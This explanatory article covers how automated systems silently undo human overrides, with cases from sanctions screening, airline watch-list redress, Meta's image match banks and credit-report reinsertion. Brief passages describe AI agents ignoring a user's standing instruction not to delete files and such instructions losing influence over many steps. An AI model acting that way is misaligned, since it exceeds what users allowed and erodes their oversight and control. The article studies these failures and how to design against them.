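# Human overrides silently undone by automated systems

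## What a human override is and how it gets undone

Banks, airlines, websites and public agencies use software to make routine decisions, and most let a person correct its mistakes. But a later run of the same software, or of another program connected to it, can restore the old result without notifying anyone.

For example, a bank's screening software stops a payment because the customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. A compliance officer compares dates of birth, concludes that the customer is a different person and releases the money. That night the software screens every customer again, finds the same resemblance and blocks the account. The officer believes the case is closed, and the customer learns of the block when their card is declined in a shop.

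Frequent rescreening is normal practice. The *Sanctions Screening Guidance* from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, accepts that it may happen as often as daily where the data change frequently. Because rescreening repeatedly flags the same innocent people, many banks keep lists of customers they have already cleared. The 2015 *False Hit Lists Guidance* from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, says that screening software typically suppresses alerts for anyone on such a list. In the example, the officer's decision never reached one of these lists.

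### The terms

An *override* is a human decision that replaces an automated output or is meant to bind an automated component from then on. The officer's release replaced an output. A user who tells an AI agent "do not delete anything until I approve" is giving a *standing instruction*, an override that limits what the agent may do later.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, uses a narrower definition. Its 2014 circular on autopilots and related systems defines an override as a crew action intended to prevent, oppose or alter what a flight guidance function is doing, without first disengaging that function. An override can be undone because the automation is still running after the person steps in, as is also the case with the bank's screening software.

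*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person's corrective role in causal terms. It calls the causal chain that unfolds without outside intervention the "default" chain. A person has a corrective role if this chain produces its output without them, but they can prevent or change that output. Correcting one output doesn't change the chain, so the next time it runs on the same case, it will produce the same output unless somebody has built the correction into it. The paper separately discusses "anticipatory control", in which a person sets limits before the system operates. A standing instruction fits that description well.

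A *re-evaluation* is any later event that makes a system decide the same matter again, such as a new scan, a fresh data file, the retraining of a model, or the next step of an agent. A *reversion* is the return of the earlier automated result after an override, with no new human decision. The FAA uses a similar term, "mode reversion", for an automatic change back to an earlier or default mode that the crew did not request and therefore may not expect.

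A reversion is *silent* when the system notifies neither the person who made the override nor the person affected. Discovering the result by accident does not count as notice, so the customer in the shop still experienced a silent reversion. The second block may look like any other in the bank's logs.

Official guidance on human oversight mostly doesn't address what happens after a person intervenes. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The operator needs a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to act on it, and intentions that fit the role. An operator could meet all four conditions and still have the decision undone overnight. In its follow-up, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making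 (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks institutions to record and analyse every override and suggests override frequency as a measure of performance, but no item covers whether an earlier override still holds. If a bank cleared the same customer on three successive mornings because its system kept reversing the decision, it would log three overrides, and its oversight might look diligent by that measure.

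### Four parts that every case shares

Each case has a component that made the first decision, a place that stores the override, an event that triggers a new decision, and a component that acts on that event. These simplified examples come from very different settings.

| Setting | First decision | Where the override sits | Trigger | What acts next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions screening | Software stops a payment | The officer's case notes | Nightly rescreening | The same software |
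| Image moderation | A classifier removes a photo | The appeal record for one post | Somebody uploads a copy | A match bank, which is a database of fingerprints of known images |
| Heating control | A schedule sets the temperature | The controller's temporary memory | The next scheduled period | The same controller |
| AI agent | The agent plans to delete old files | An earlier message from the user | The agent's next step | The same agent |

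The component that acts last may be the one that made the original decision, or it may belong to another organisation. Either way, it matters where the override is stored, because many organisations keep it only as a note about the past. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for human approvals in AI workflows, states that "Logs describe past events; they do not authorize the next action." An entry that reads "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved or which version of the policy applied, so a program that read it would have little information to act on. The design therefore requires the acting component to check a structured record of the decision before it does anything irreversible.

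### Three ways an override fails

The later component may lack access to the override, fail to recognize that it applies, or give it too little weight. All three failures occurred in the American scheme for air travellers whom airlines kept confusing with people on terrorist watch lists. *Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security Traveler Redress Inquiry Program* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2009) examined the scheme.

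An override is invisible when the component that acts never receives a record of it. For example, the officer's notes may be in a case-management tool while the screening software reads only the customer file and the sanctions list. In the airline scheme, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) held almost 71,000 records of cleared travellers but did not send airlines the about 64% that it classed as inactive.

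Recognition fails when a system has the record but does not connect it to the case at hand. A bank might file a clearance under an account number and then give the customer a new account. The TSA used one set of name-matching rules to choose which clearances to send out, and required airlines to use another to flag passengers. The inspectors found 2,904 clearances that the TSA had set aside as inactive even though the airlines' rules would have flagged those travellers. Under a later system, the department issued redress numbers, which let the matching program link a traveller to the result of the earlier case, according to DHS's *Redress Control Numbers*.

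An override gets too little weight when the component has the record and connects it to the right case, but follows another rule anyway. For example, airlines had to check the identity documents of every possible watch-list match, even if the person was on the cleared list. Most cleared travellers therefore still could not print a boarding pass at home, which had been their most common complaint.

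The last two failures take a different form in AI agents. *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls them ambiguous uptake and authority erosion. In ambiguous uptake, the model has to guess what a free-text correction covers and how long it applies. In authority erosion, the model reads an instruction correctly, but the instruction loses influence as other text accumulates around it.

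A fix for one of these failures can leave the others unsolved. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that designers ensure automated responses do not override human commands, and cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts. That rule gives human commands priority over automated ones, but it would not have helped a traveller whose clearance the airline had never received.

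Recognition is probably the hardest of the three to get right, since loose matching also does harm. If the bank's software treats every customer called "J. Khan" as the one the officer cleared, it will clear people nobody has checked. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn of this error, and their design reuses an earlier approval only when the policy version is the same, the normalized case details match exactly and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. Exact matching will miss some cases where the earlier decision did apply. In their design, a missed match creates some extra work because the case goes to a person, but in the bank example it restores the block.

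### How long an override survives

Small failure rates add up over repeated decisions. Suppose that a system re-evaluates a case once a day, and that each time there is a probability *p* that it ignores the override and restores the old result. The override survives the first day with probability 1 − *p*. To survive two days it must escape twice, with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and so on. The chance that it survives *n* days is

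(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each daily re-evaluation has a 5% chance of undoing an override (*p* = 0.05), the override's chance of surviving 30 days is 0.95^30, or about 21%. The chance of survival falls below 50% on day 14, and the average time to the first reversion is 1/*p*, or 20 days. With *p* = 0.01, about 74% of overrides last 30 days but fewer than 3% last a year. For 95% of its clearances to last a year of nightly screening, a bank would need *p* to be about 0.00014, or roughly one failure in 7,100 re-evaluations. These values of *p* are illustrative, but they suggest that testing an override the next morning is a poor way to predict whether it will still be in place months later.

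The variable *n* is the number of re-evaluations, which equals the number of days in the example only because the bank screens once a day. An AI agent may take a hundred steps in an afternoon. If it has a 1% chance of ignoring a standing instruction at each step, it has about a 37% chance of following the instruction through all hundred.

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that each re-evaluation is independent. Much software instead applies a fixed rule to the same data and gets the same answer each time, so an override that survives the first night also survives the second. If a bank's software always ignores 5% of clearances because of how staff filed them, and always honours the rest, the bank loses 5% of them on the first night, as the formula predicts. After 30 days it has still lost only 5%, while the formula predicts a loss of 79%.

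Mixtures fall in between. If half of all overrides face no risk and half face a daily risk of 10%, the average daily risk is again 5%, but about 52% survive 30 days. Putting the average *p* into the formula understates how many overrides survive whenever their risks differ and each one's risk stays constant.

The assumption of a constant *p* can also fail because the risk rises. Tran and colleagues argue that instructions to agents lose influence with age. Where that happens, *p* rises over time, and an estimate from the first few steps will understate the risk. The risk may also stay near zero for months and then jump when somebody installs a new model or loads a new data file, which can undo many overrides at once. When the risk changes, each re-evaluation needs its own *p*, the chance of reversion given that the override has lasted until then. The probability that the override survives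 *n* re-evaluations is the product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

### What looks like a silent reversion but is something else

If a customer is blocked on Monday, talks to the bank on Tuesday and is blocked again on Wednesday, the bank may have gone back on its word, as the customer will naturally assume, but there are three other possible explanations.

The override may never have taken effect. If a clerk marks a payment as released but the message to the payment system fails, the original hold continues. The system has not re-evaluated anything, so the fix is to make sure the decision reaches it, rather than to protect the decision afterwards. Staff may also have decided less than the customer thought. In *DRN-6031899*, a British Financial Ombudsman Service ruling on a complaint against Lloyds Bank, a customer regained access to his account after a phone call, but the bank blocked him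 again two days later when he retried a payment to the same company. The call had restored his access without clearing the payment, which the bank still regarded as high risk because the companies register showed the payee as dissolved. The second block therefore did not undo a human decision to clear the payment, and the ombudsman found no error in it.

New evidence may have justified the change. People sometimes clear the wrong customer, and customers who were rightly cleared can change. OFAC warns banks against letting a clearance suppress alerts indefinitely. It suggests that a new or altered sanctions entry resembling a cleared customer should produce a new alert, and that banks should amend their lists when sanctions programmes change. It also suggests that banks review a clearance when there is a meaningful change in the customer's details, such as ownership, address or date of birth.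 A block that results from such a change has new grounds, even if it looks identical to the old one from outside.

A reversion can be hard to distinguish from a new decision based on new evidence, because some data has nearly always changed since the override. A reasonable test is to rerun the decision without the new information. If the block disappears, the new evidence produced it. If the block remains, the system would have imposed it regardless of the officer's decision, so it is a reversion even if the new evidence happens to justify it.

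Finally, the override may have expired under a rule that the people concerned knew about. An operator who tells a fleet of robots to keep to separate zones for the next five planning cycles has no reason to complain when they mix in the sixth. But if the expiry date is in a configuration file that neither the officer nor the customer knew about, it surprises them as much as a fault would.

### Persistence rules, provenance and conflict detection

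A *persistence rule* states how long an override lasts, what it covers and what may end it. The bank's rule might keep a clearance in force until the customer's details or the matching sanctions entry changes and then send the case back to an officer.

*Provenance* is a record of who or what set a value, when, and why. Without it, a program that finds "cleared" in one file and "blocked" in another cannot determine which value came from a person who had investigated.

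*Conflict detection* is a check that a program makes before writing, to find out whether the write would undo someone else's change. If it would, the program can hold the write and ask a person to decide.

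## Moderation systems that undo a successful appeal

When a social media company wrongly removes a photo, the person who posted it can appeal and get it back. But anyone who posts the same photo later may still lose it, including the person who won the appeal, because the company keeps a fingerprint of the image after the appeal and removes every copy it finds.

### How a match bank works

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls its collections of fingerprints Media Matching Service banks. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes how they work:

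1. A reviewer judges that an image breaks one of Meta's rules and sends it for banking. For the banks that cover dangerous organisations, a second reviewer has to agree.
2. Software converts the image into a string of data called a hash, which serves as the fingerprint, and stores it in a bank for one policy or part of a policy.
3. The software hashes newly uploaded images and compares them with the stored hashes. Meta can also set a bank to scan images that are already on the platform.
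4. When it finds a match, the software takes whatever action Meta has chosen for that bank. It may delete the post, cover it with a warning screen or leave it alone.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital rights group, concluded in a comment on the same case that Meta probably uses perceptual hashing. This technique still recognizes an image after small changes, such as a watermark or a rotation, but it usually fails after larger changes, such as text written across the picture.

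Platforms find new violations with classifiers, which estimate whether a post is likely to break a rule. A matching program only checks whether an image is the same as one stored in a bank, regardless of the caption or whether the poster is a journalist. It therefore applies the original reviewer's judgement to every match, even if that judgement was wrong.

A successful appeal normally changes the record of a single post, which the matching program doesn't consult. If the bank is set to check only new uploads, the restored post stays up, but new copies of it can still be removed. If the bank also scans old posts, the override lasts only until the next scan, unless staff have exempted the post or deleted the hash. Without either step, the chance *p* of a reversion at each comparison is close to 1, because an exact copy is almost certain to match.

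### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests that followed a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment on another user's post. It imitated the crest of the national police, with three officers beating a person bleeding on the ground. In January 2022, Meta's software removed the comment because the cartoon matched an entry in an image bank on criminal organisations. Three people had viewed the comment by then, and nobody had reported it.

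A reviewer had put the cartoon into the bank by mistake, despite the two-person rule. When the user appealed, Meta dropped its original ground for the removal but upheld the removal under its violence and incitement policy. Meta concluded that both decisions were wrong only after the Board selected the case. It restored the comment about a month after removing it.

Of the 215 users who appealed the removal of the same cartoon, 210 (98%) won. Yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. Meta then reversed the remaining removals and the associated account penalties. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, arguing that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The Board called the scale of the error "extremely disproportionate", even for a company of Meta's size.

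The ruling does not record whether the software removed any restored post a second time. The evidence is that the bank kept an image that reviewers had cleared 210 times, so those decisions would not have helped the next person to post the cartoon.

Meta had a system for spotting banked images with many successful appeals, and it sent an alert to an engineering team around the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, the company still had not reviewed the cartoon. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had passed the alert to the staff who could re-examine the image.

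### How many appeals should be enough

A simple calculation suggests how quickly appeals can expose a bad entry in an image bank. Suppose 1% of the images are there by mistake, so the odds that a given entry is a mistake start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that reviewers restore 90% of acceptable posts on appeal and wrongly restore 10% of posts that break the rules. A successful appeal is then nine times as likely if the entry is a mistake, so each success multiplies the odds of a mistake by nine.

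| Successful appeals in a row | Probability that the entry is a mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 99% |

These error rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that reviewers judge independently. In practice they follow the same guidelines and may share a misunderstanding, so the fourth successful appeal adds less evidence than the table shows. A reviewer may also restore a post because of its caption, and that decision reveals little about the image. However, Meta told the Board that banks can provide guidance to reviewers of banked content, and the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that knowing about a match could influence them. If that makes reviewers more reluctant to restore a post, each restoration is stronger evidence than it appears.

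A handful of successful appeals would justify at least pausing the removals while somebody reviews the entry again, so 210 should not have been necessary.

### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images whose removal prompts many appeals, many of them successful, set time limits for removing images banked by mistake once it has flagged them, and publish error rates for each content policy. Meta responded on its page *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023.

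Meta partly agreed to the first recommendation. It reported that alerts for sudden rises in appeals already ran across most banks and notified operations staff who could remove a bad entry. Those staff also move acceptable images into "ignore" banks, which prevent future removals. An ignore bank extends a decision about one post to the image itself, much as a financial firm's list of cleared customers stops repeated alerts about the same person.

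Meta also expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a cluster of content after a small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is reasonable. Reviewers then re-examine the content and can remove it from the bank. This design fits the calculation above because it responds to a few consistent results instead of waiting for hundreds. Meta did not publish the number or ratio of appeals that triggers a pause. It said it could not impose one solution because different teams run different banks.

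Meta promised more consistent governance but no universal deadline. For some established banks, staff had 48 hours to identify items with high appeal rates, which were then considered for "potential re-review and removal". That deadline covers only detection, and in the cartoon case the delay came after a prompt alert.

Meta refused the third recommendation, arguing that figures for individual banks could confuse people without enough context, because a later stage of moderation may correct an earlier error. But the Board had asked for figures by policy, which would have combined the banks that enforce the same policy. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the cartoon case, in which the later stage corrected 210 removals but left their cause in place.

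Without those rates, outsiders have only scattered figures. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed to Meta's disclosure, in a report for early 2022, that it had restored more than 413,000 pieces of content after a bug in its matching technology. Such a bug is a different fault from a wrong entry in a bank, and no one can calculate an error rate from this figure without the total number of matches.

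Meta (2023) reported that it had finished introducing notices worldwide that tell users whether automation or human review led to the removal of their content. A removal with such a notice is not strictly silent, because the affected user hears about it. But the word "automation" doesn't tell users that the image is in a bank, or that others have already won appeals over it. The Center for Democracy & Technology had asked Meta to disclose the match and to let users appeal the bank entry, which would let one successful appeal protect everyone who posts the image.

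### Meta's rules since 2024

In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta described a new tool that detects when a banked image matches a large volume of acceptable content. The tool pauses further action on the image until somebody reviews it, which Meta expects to happen within 36 hours. If the reviewer finds the image acceptable, it is removed from the bank.

The report on the second half of 2025 adds a more important rule. Meta pauses enforcement when the system detects a high volume of matches, and suspends it permanently if reviewers miss the target time. In 2022, enforcement against the cartoon continued for at least a month because an alert went unanswered. Under the newer rule, a similar delay would end the removals, provided that the image had already triggered a pause.

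If Meta wrongly adds a photo to a bank and only five people post it, there is no spike to detect. Those five people depend on a reviewer thinking to question the entry, or on the appeals circuit breaker if the team that runs the bank has adopted it.

Meta now considers the recommendation on time limits complete. It shared the finished guidance with the Board confidentially, so the public does not know what counts as a high volume. The Board had also asked for a year of data on how well Meta was meeting its own targets, but the public update does not mention any.

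The same report refers to a company-wide shift "away from automated detection in favor of user reports" and the first version of a new system for measuring the accuracy of enforcement. Fewer automated searches for violations should reduce wrongful removals of that kind. But the shift hasn't made match banks obsolete, since Meta was still revising its guidance for them in late 2025. A user report can also lead to a new bank entry, after which the software can remove copies without further reports.

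### A post removed twice in London

Some apparent automated reversals involve a new human decision. The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) concerns an Instagram account that promoted British music. In January 2022, the account posted a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe" by the rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a style of rap whose lyrics often describe street violence. London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review all posts containing the track because they feared it could provoke retaliation between gangs. Readers can tell from the ruling which actions were taken by people and which by software.

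| Event | Who or what acted |
|---|---|
| First removal of the clip, after the police request | Meta's specialist staff |
| Restoration on appeal, after the user complained within hours | An ordinary reviewer |
| Second removal, eight days later, after another police request | Meta's specialist staff |
| Removal of 52 posts of the track by other accounts | Meta's staff |
| Removal of 112 more matching posts | A match bank |
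| Deletion of the artist's disabled account | A routine automated process |

The second removal was therefore not a reversion. The appeal had reached an ordinary reviewer by mistake. Meta did not normally allow appeals against decisions by its specialist staff, because it did not want reviewers who lacked the specialists' background information to reverse them. The user received notices of both removals, but neither notice mentioned the police.

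Meta's concern about uninformed reviewers is reasonable, but in this case more information did not guarantee a better decision. The Board agreed with the ordinary reviewer, found too little evidence of a credible threat, and overturned Meta's decision. It also found that Meta's specialists had misread some of the slang. They took "mash" to mean cannabis, while the Board's experts understood it as a gun, and they also misread "bun", which the experts read as "shot". Meta's *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board* describes the company's later work on the Board's recommendation to open decisions by specialist staff to appeals.

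Meta added the clip to a bank for violence and incitement, which automatically removed it from other people's accounts 112 times over seven months. The Board later rejected the judgement about the original post that had led to these removals. The Board's rulings bind Meta on the post in question, but for identical content in a similar context, Meta must only assess whether applying the decision is feasible.

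When Meta removed the track from Chinx (OS)'s own account, it also applied a penalty, or "strike", that took the account over the limit for permanent disabling. After six months, an automated process deleted the disabled account and everything in it, although the Board was already considering the case. When the Board asked Meta to refer the artist's post as well, the post no longer existed. The deletion had therefore prevented an override rather than undone one. The Board recommended that Meta preserve accounts and posts that are subject to an open investigation.

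### Wikipedia's limits on its own bot

Wikipedia also removes bad material automatically, but people can override its anti-vandalism program, ClueBot NG, more easily. When the program classifies a new edit as vandalism, it restores the previous version of the page. Any editor who thinks it made a mistake can put the text back. ClueBot NG normally reverts the same editor on the same page no more than once a day, so the second attempt stays up unless another person or program removes it.

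This limit works without a record of the override. The bot stops after one attempt and leaves the dispute to people, so it doesn't have to detect that an editor has won an argument or determine how far the result extends. Wikipedia also keeps a public history of each page, where the editor can see what the bot removed and when.

Editors can keep the bot off a page by adding a tag to the page's source text. Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* describes the bot as "exclusion compliant", which means it does not edit pages with a tag that excludes it. The tag can exclude all bots that follow the convention or only those it names. If the bot malfunctions more widely, an administrator can shut it down by changing a designated wiki page to "False", and other editors can report the problem on a noticeboard.

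These rules also help vandals. Someone who reposts an insult an hour after the bot removed it will probably get past the bot the second time. Wikipedia can accept this because volunteers watch many of its pages and can undo a bad edit with a few clicks. A social media company has no equivalent group watching each user's posts, and some of the material it removes does lasting harm if it reappears even briefly.

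### Material that must not come back

Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case for a durable bank. Sharing them is illegal in most countries whatever the context, so a match with a known image is strong evidence of a violation, and a rule that allowed a second upload would be indefensible. The Center for Democracy & Technology criticized Meta's use of banks for other content but accepted that matching has worked relatively well here, citing PhotoDNA, a tool that Meta and other companies use to find and report such images.

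Durable banks can also protect adults. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) includes a case in which someone posted an explicit AI-generated image of a woman on Instagram. Another user reported it as pornography, but Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then closed the user's appeal. After the Board selected the case, Meta removed the post and added the image to a bank. Without that entry, every new upload would have undone the removal, and someone would have had to repeat the reporting process.

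A bank is thus a way to make a human decision last. The cartoon case was unfair because a reviewer's decision to remove the image applied to every copy, while each of the 210 decisions to restore it applied to only one post. Moving the image to an ignore bank would have made the decisions to restore it apply to every copy too.

Ignore banks can also fail, because the same picture can be acceptable in one post and harmful in another. A photograph of people killed in a terrorist attack may appear in both a news report and a post celebrating the attack. An enforcement bank that deletes every copy will remove the news report, and an ignore bank could leave the celebratory post online. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that Meta automatically remove only content that breaks its rules in every context, and send other matches to human moderators, who should be able to challenge the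 bank entry. That would catch more mistakes, but it would require more reviewers and leave some harmful copies online while they await review.

The delay matters most after an attack, when people may upload the same video thousands of times. After the 2022 shooting in Buffalo, New York, a Meta spokesperson told journalists that the company had added several versions of the attacker's video to a database for detecting and removing it. Under the 2025 rule, a surge of uploads could trigger a pause, and a late review would end enforcement permanently. People who wanted to spread such a video would therefore have a reason to upload many copies. Meta's public summary describes no exception for severe material, although the confidential guidance may contain one. For a bank of child abuse images, the safer default is to keep blocking copies until a person decides the entry is wrong.

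## Data feeds that bring back deleted records

Match banks undo successful appeals because they recognize copies so reliably, whereas a credit reporting agency may delete a false debt after a complaint, then fail to recognize the same debt when it arrives again.

### Where the entries in a credit file come from

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three largest credit reporting agencies in the United States, sell reports that lenders, landlords and employers use to judge applicants. Most of the information comes from banks, card companies and debt collectors, which US law calls *furnishers*. Furnishers usually send the agencies data files listing their customers' accounts once a month. Each agency's software matches each account to a person and adds or updates an entry, called a *tradeline*, with details such as the balance and any missed payments.

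A person who finds an error can dispute it. The agency normally sends the furnisher an electronic form with a numeric code for the type of complaint, and the furnisher replies with a two-digit code for keeping, changing or deleting the entry. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the agency has 30 days to reinvestigate, or up to 45 if the person sends more information during that time. It must then delete or modify anything inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable.

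The override here is that deletion or correction. Sometimes an employee has reviewed the evidence closely, and sometimes software has applied the furnisher's reply automatically. Either way, the person who asked for the change expects it to last.

The deletion changes only the agency's copy. The agency must tell the furnisher, but the debt stays in the furnisher's accounts until someone there removes it, and those accounts supply the next file. When that file arrives, if the agency's software doesn't match the debt to the one the agency deleted, it adds the debt as a new account. The term for this in US law is *reinsertion*.

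The furnisher may not agree that there was a mistake. An agency must delete what it cannot verify, so if a bank answers too late, the agency can delete an entry the bank still believes is true. The bank then has no obvious reason to stop reporting that entry.

### Suppression and hard deletion at Equifax

The most detailed public account of how reinsertion happens is the 2025 *Consent Order* against Equifax from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer finance in the United States. The bureau found that Equifax, which handled about 765,000 disputes a month, had inadequate procedures to identify and prevent improper reinsertion. Equifax agreed to pay a $15 million penalty but neither admitted nor denied the findings.

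The penalty also covered other faults, including a software error in 2022 that lowered more than 600,000 people's credit scores by at least ten points. Even if the whole penalty had been for mishandled disputes, it would come to about $1.63 for each dispute Equifax handled in a year.

Equifax's general policy was to *suppress* an item that it deleted after a dispute. A suppressed item no longer appears on reports, but the system keeps a trace of it so that the software can block the item if a furnisher sends it again. In some circumstances Equifax instead "hard deleted" the item and kept no trace, which left the software with no record of the rejected debt to compare with the next file. A person with a false debt on file might still ask for hard deletion because it sounds more thorough.

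Suppression also offered limited protection. Equifax generally let a deleted item back in unless certain fields in the old and new records matched exactly or differed only trivially. The CFPB pointed out that the same information could therefore get past the check if a different furnisher submitted it. This matters most when a lender sells a debt to a collector.

Equifax also let some furnishers send batch files that wrongly overwrote information it might already have corrected. This can undo a correction to an entry that belongs in the file but had a wrong value. Suppose Equifax changes the balance on a paid-off loan from $900 to zero, but the lender's next batch still lists $900. If the software just saves the newest file, the correction disappears. Programmers call this a *lost update*, where one writer's change vanishes because another saved a version based on older data.

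### A debt that returns under another name

Suppose a bank attaches a stranger's unpaid credit card debt to the file of Elena, a woman with a similar name. She disputes the debt, and the credit reporting agency deletes and suppresses it. The bank never corrects its own collections system. Eight months later, it sells a bundle of unpaid debts, including this one, to a debt buyer, which gives the account a new number, adds interest and reports it under Elena's name.

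| Field | Suppressed record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting company | The bank | The debt buyer |
| Account number | 50718 | DB-22946 |
| Current balance | $1,840 | $2,015 |
| Original creditor | The bank | The bank |
| First missed payment | March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Highest balance before the sale | $1,840 | $1,840 |

The CFPB did not publish the list of fields that Equifax compared. These two records have different companies and account numbers, so software that requires both to match would treat the debt as new. It would not detect a reinsertion, so it would not send Elena a warning, and she would find out when a landlord turned her down.

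The last three rows show that the agency had enough information to suspect that the debts were the same. In a separate lawsuit against Experian, the CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) lists similar fields that Experian allegedly failed to compare: the date of first delinquency, the recent and highest balances, and the original creditor's name. According to the complaint, Experian's procedures blocked a deleted debt from reappearing only if the same furnisher sent it again.

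### Why a second dispute may not help

Elena can dispute the debt again, but at Equifax she would have had trouble explaining what had happened, because the company had no code for a dispute about previously deleted information. Even when a consumer complained that an item had come back, Equifax typically did not check whether it had removed that item before. It coded the complaint as a first dispute and did not tell the furnisher that the consumer had won the earlier one.

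Such a check was difficult because Equifax staff had to gather information about past disputes from several systems and reconstruct the results. The CFPB also found that Equifax knew it lacked procedures for identifying these consumers but had not devoted the resources needed to fix this.

A separate rule could count a consumer's earlier successes against them. If somebody disputed the same item more than twice within 90 days, Equifax presumed that the later disputes were frivolous or irrelevant unless they contained new information. The law does allow an agency to end a frivolous dispute, and the rule makes sense for someone who keeps resubmitting a claim that the agency has properly rejected. But consider a hard-deleted debt that returns with each monthly file:

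| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The consumer disputes the debt |
| 30 | Equifax deletes it |
| 40 | The furnisher's next file brings it back |
| 42 | The consumer disputes it again |
| 65 | Equifax deletes it again |
| 70 | Another file brings it back |
| 72 | The consumer sends a third dispute, which Equifax presumes is frivolous |

The consumer has won two disputes and may have no new documents to send, because the old ones already proved the point. Equifax lacked adequate procedures for distinguishing this person from someone who had lost two disputes.

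Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 consumers by letter that an investigation was still in progress when it had ended. In other letters, it confirmed the disputed information as accurate and announced its deletion on the same page. A person who receives such a letter and later sees the debt on a report can't easily tell whether it was deleted and then restored or never deleted.

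That uncertainty also makes the problem hard to measure. The CFPB gave no count of reinserted items at Equifax, and its complaint statistics are only indirect evidence. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of consumers who complained about the relevant issues said they had already disputed the matter with the agency. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's rate rose to about 90% in 2024. Poor records could explain the gap at Equifax. But the CFPB warned that credit repair firms and undisclosed third parties submit complaints through its system, so some of the earlier disputes may never have happened.

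### The cost of looser matching

An agency could catch Elena's debt by comparing the original creditor and the date of the first missed payment instead of the company and account number. But that rule would also confuse some separate debts. A person who loses their job might miss payments on two cards from the same bank in the same month. If the agency had deleted one of those debts because of an error, the rule could block the other, which is genuine.

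In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 new debts arrive in files that already contain a suppressed debt. In 2,000 cases, the new debt is the suppressed one coming back. The strict rule catches 10% of those and makes no false matches. The looser rule catches 90% but also wrongly matches 5% of the 8,000 unrelated debts.

| Matching rule | Deleted debts caught | Deleted debts let back in | Unrelated debts blocked |
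|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Looser | 1,800 | 200 | 400 |

The looser rule stops 1,600 more deleted debts from returning but wrongly blocks 400 genuine ones. If every deleted debt was false, the looser rule does less harm overall unless hiding a genuine debt is more than four times as harmful as restoring a false one.

However, agencies also delete true debts that a furnisher fails to verify in time. If a quarter of the deleted debts were true, the extra 1,600 blocks would stop 1,200 false debts and 400 true ones. Including the 400 unrelated debts, the looser rule would hide 800 true debts to keep out 1,200 false ones. It would then do more harm than good if hiding a true debt were more than one and a half times as harmful as letting a false one return.

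Lenders would bear much of the cost of debts missing from the files, since they might approve loans the borrower can't repay. Lenders, unlike most of the people in the files, are also the agencies' customers. That gives an agency a commercial reason to prefer the strict rule, even where the looser one would do less harm overall.

### What US law requires when a deleted item returns

The calculation assumes that the agency must either block a matching debt or accept it. Under US law, the agency can also hold the debt until the furnisher vouches for it. Before Congress rewrote this part of the law in 1996, the law required agencies to delete inaccurate information promptly but had no rule about its return.

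Under section 1681i(a)(5)(B) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, an agency may not reinsert deleted information unless the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate. This requirement makes looser matching much less risky. If the software wrongly links two different debts, the furnisher of the genuine one can confirm it, so the mistake causes only some paperwork and a delay. The rule also allows correct reinsertions, as when a bank finds the missing loan agreement a month after the deadline.

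The certificate is only as reliable as the furnisher's knowledge. The statute does not specify what evidence a furnisher needs, and a debt buyer may have little more than the spreadsheet that came with the purchase. In Elena's case, the buyer might certify the debt in good faith because the bank's data still list her as the borrower.

The agency must also notify the consumer in writing within five business days after a reinsertion. The notice must name the furnisher, give its telephone number if reasonably available, and explain that the consumer may add a statement disputing the information. Because the notice comes after the reinsertion, a mortgage lender could see the debt before the consumer knows it is back on file. But the consumer does find out, and learns whom to contact.

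Both safeguards depend on recognizing the returning item. If the software treats Elena's debt as a new account, the agency will not require certification or send her a letter. Section 1681i(a)(5)(C) therefore requires agencies to maintain "reasonable procedures" to prevent deleted information from reappearing, but it does not define an adequate match. Equifax failed to recognize some returning items, and the CFPB also found cases in which the company recognized a reinsertion but neither required certification nor notified the consumer on time.

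The certification and notice rules may also have a gap. An agency can respond to an error by deleting an item or modifying it, but these rules mention only information that the agency "deleted". Read literally, they would not cover the loan whose balance goes from zero back to $900. A general duty to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of reports would still apply, and the CFPB included overwriting by batch files in its findings on reinsertion.

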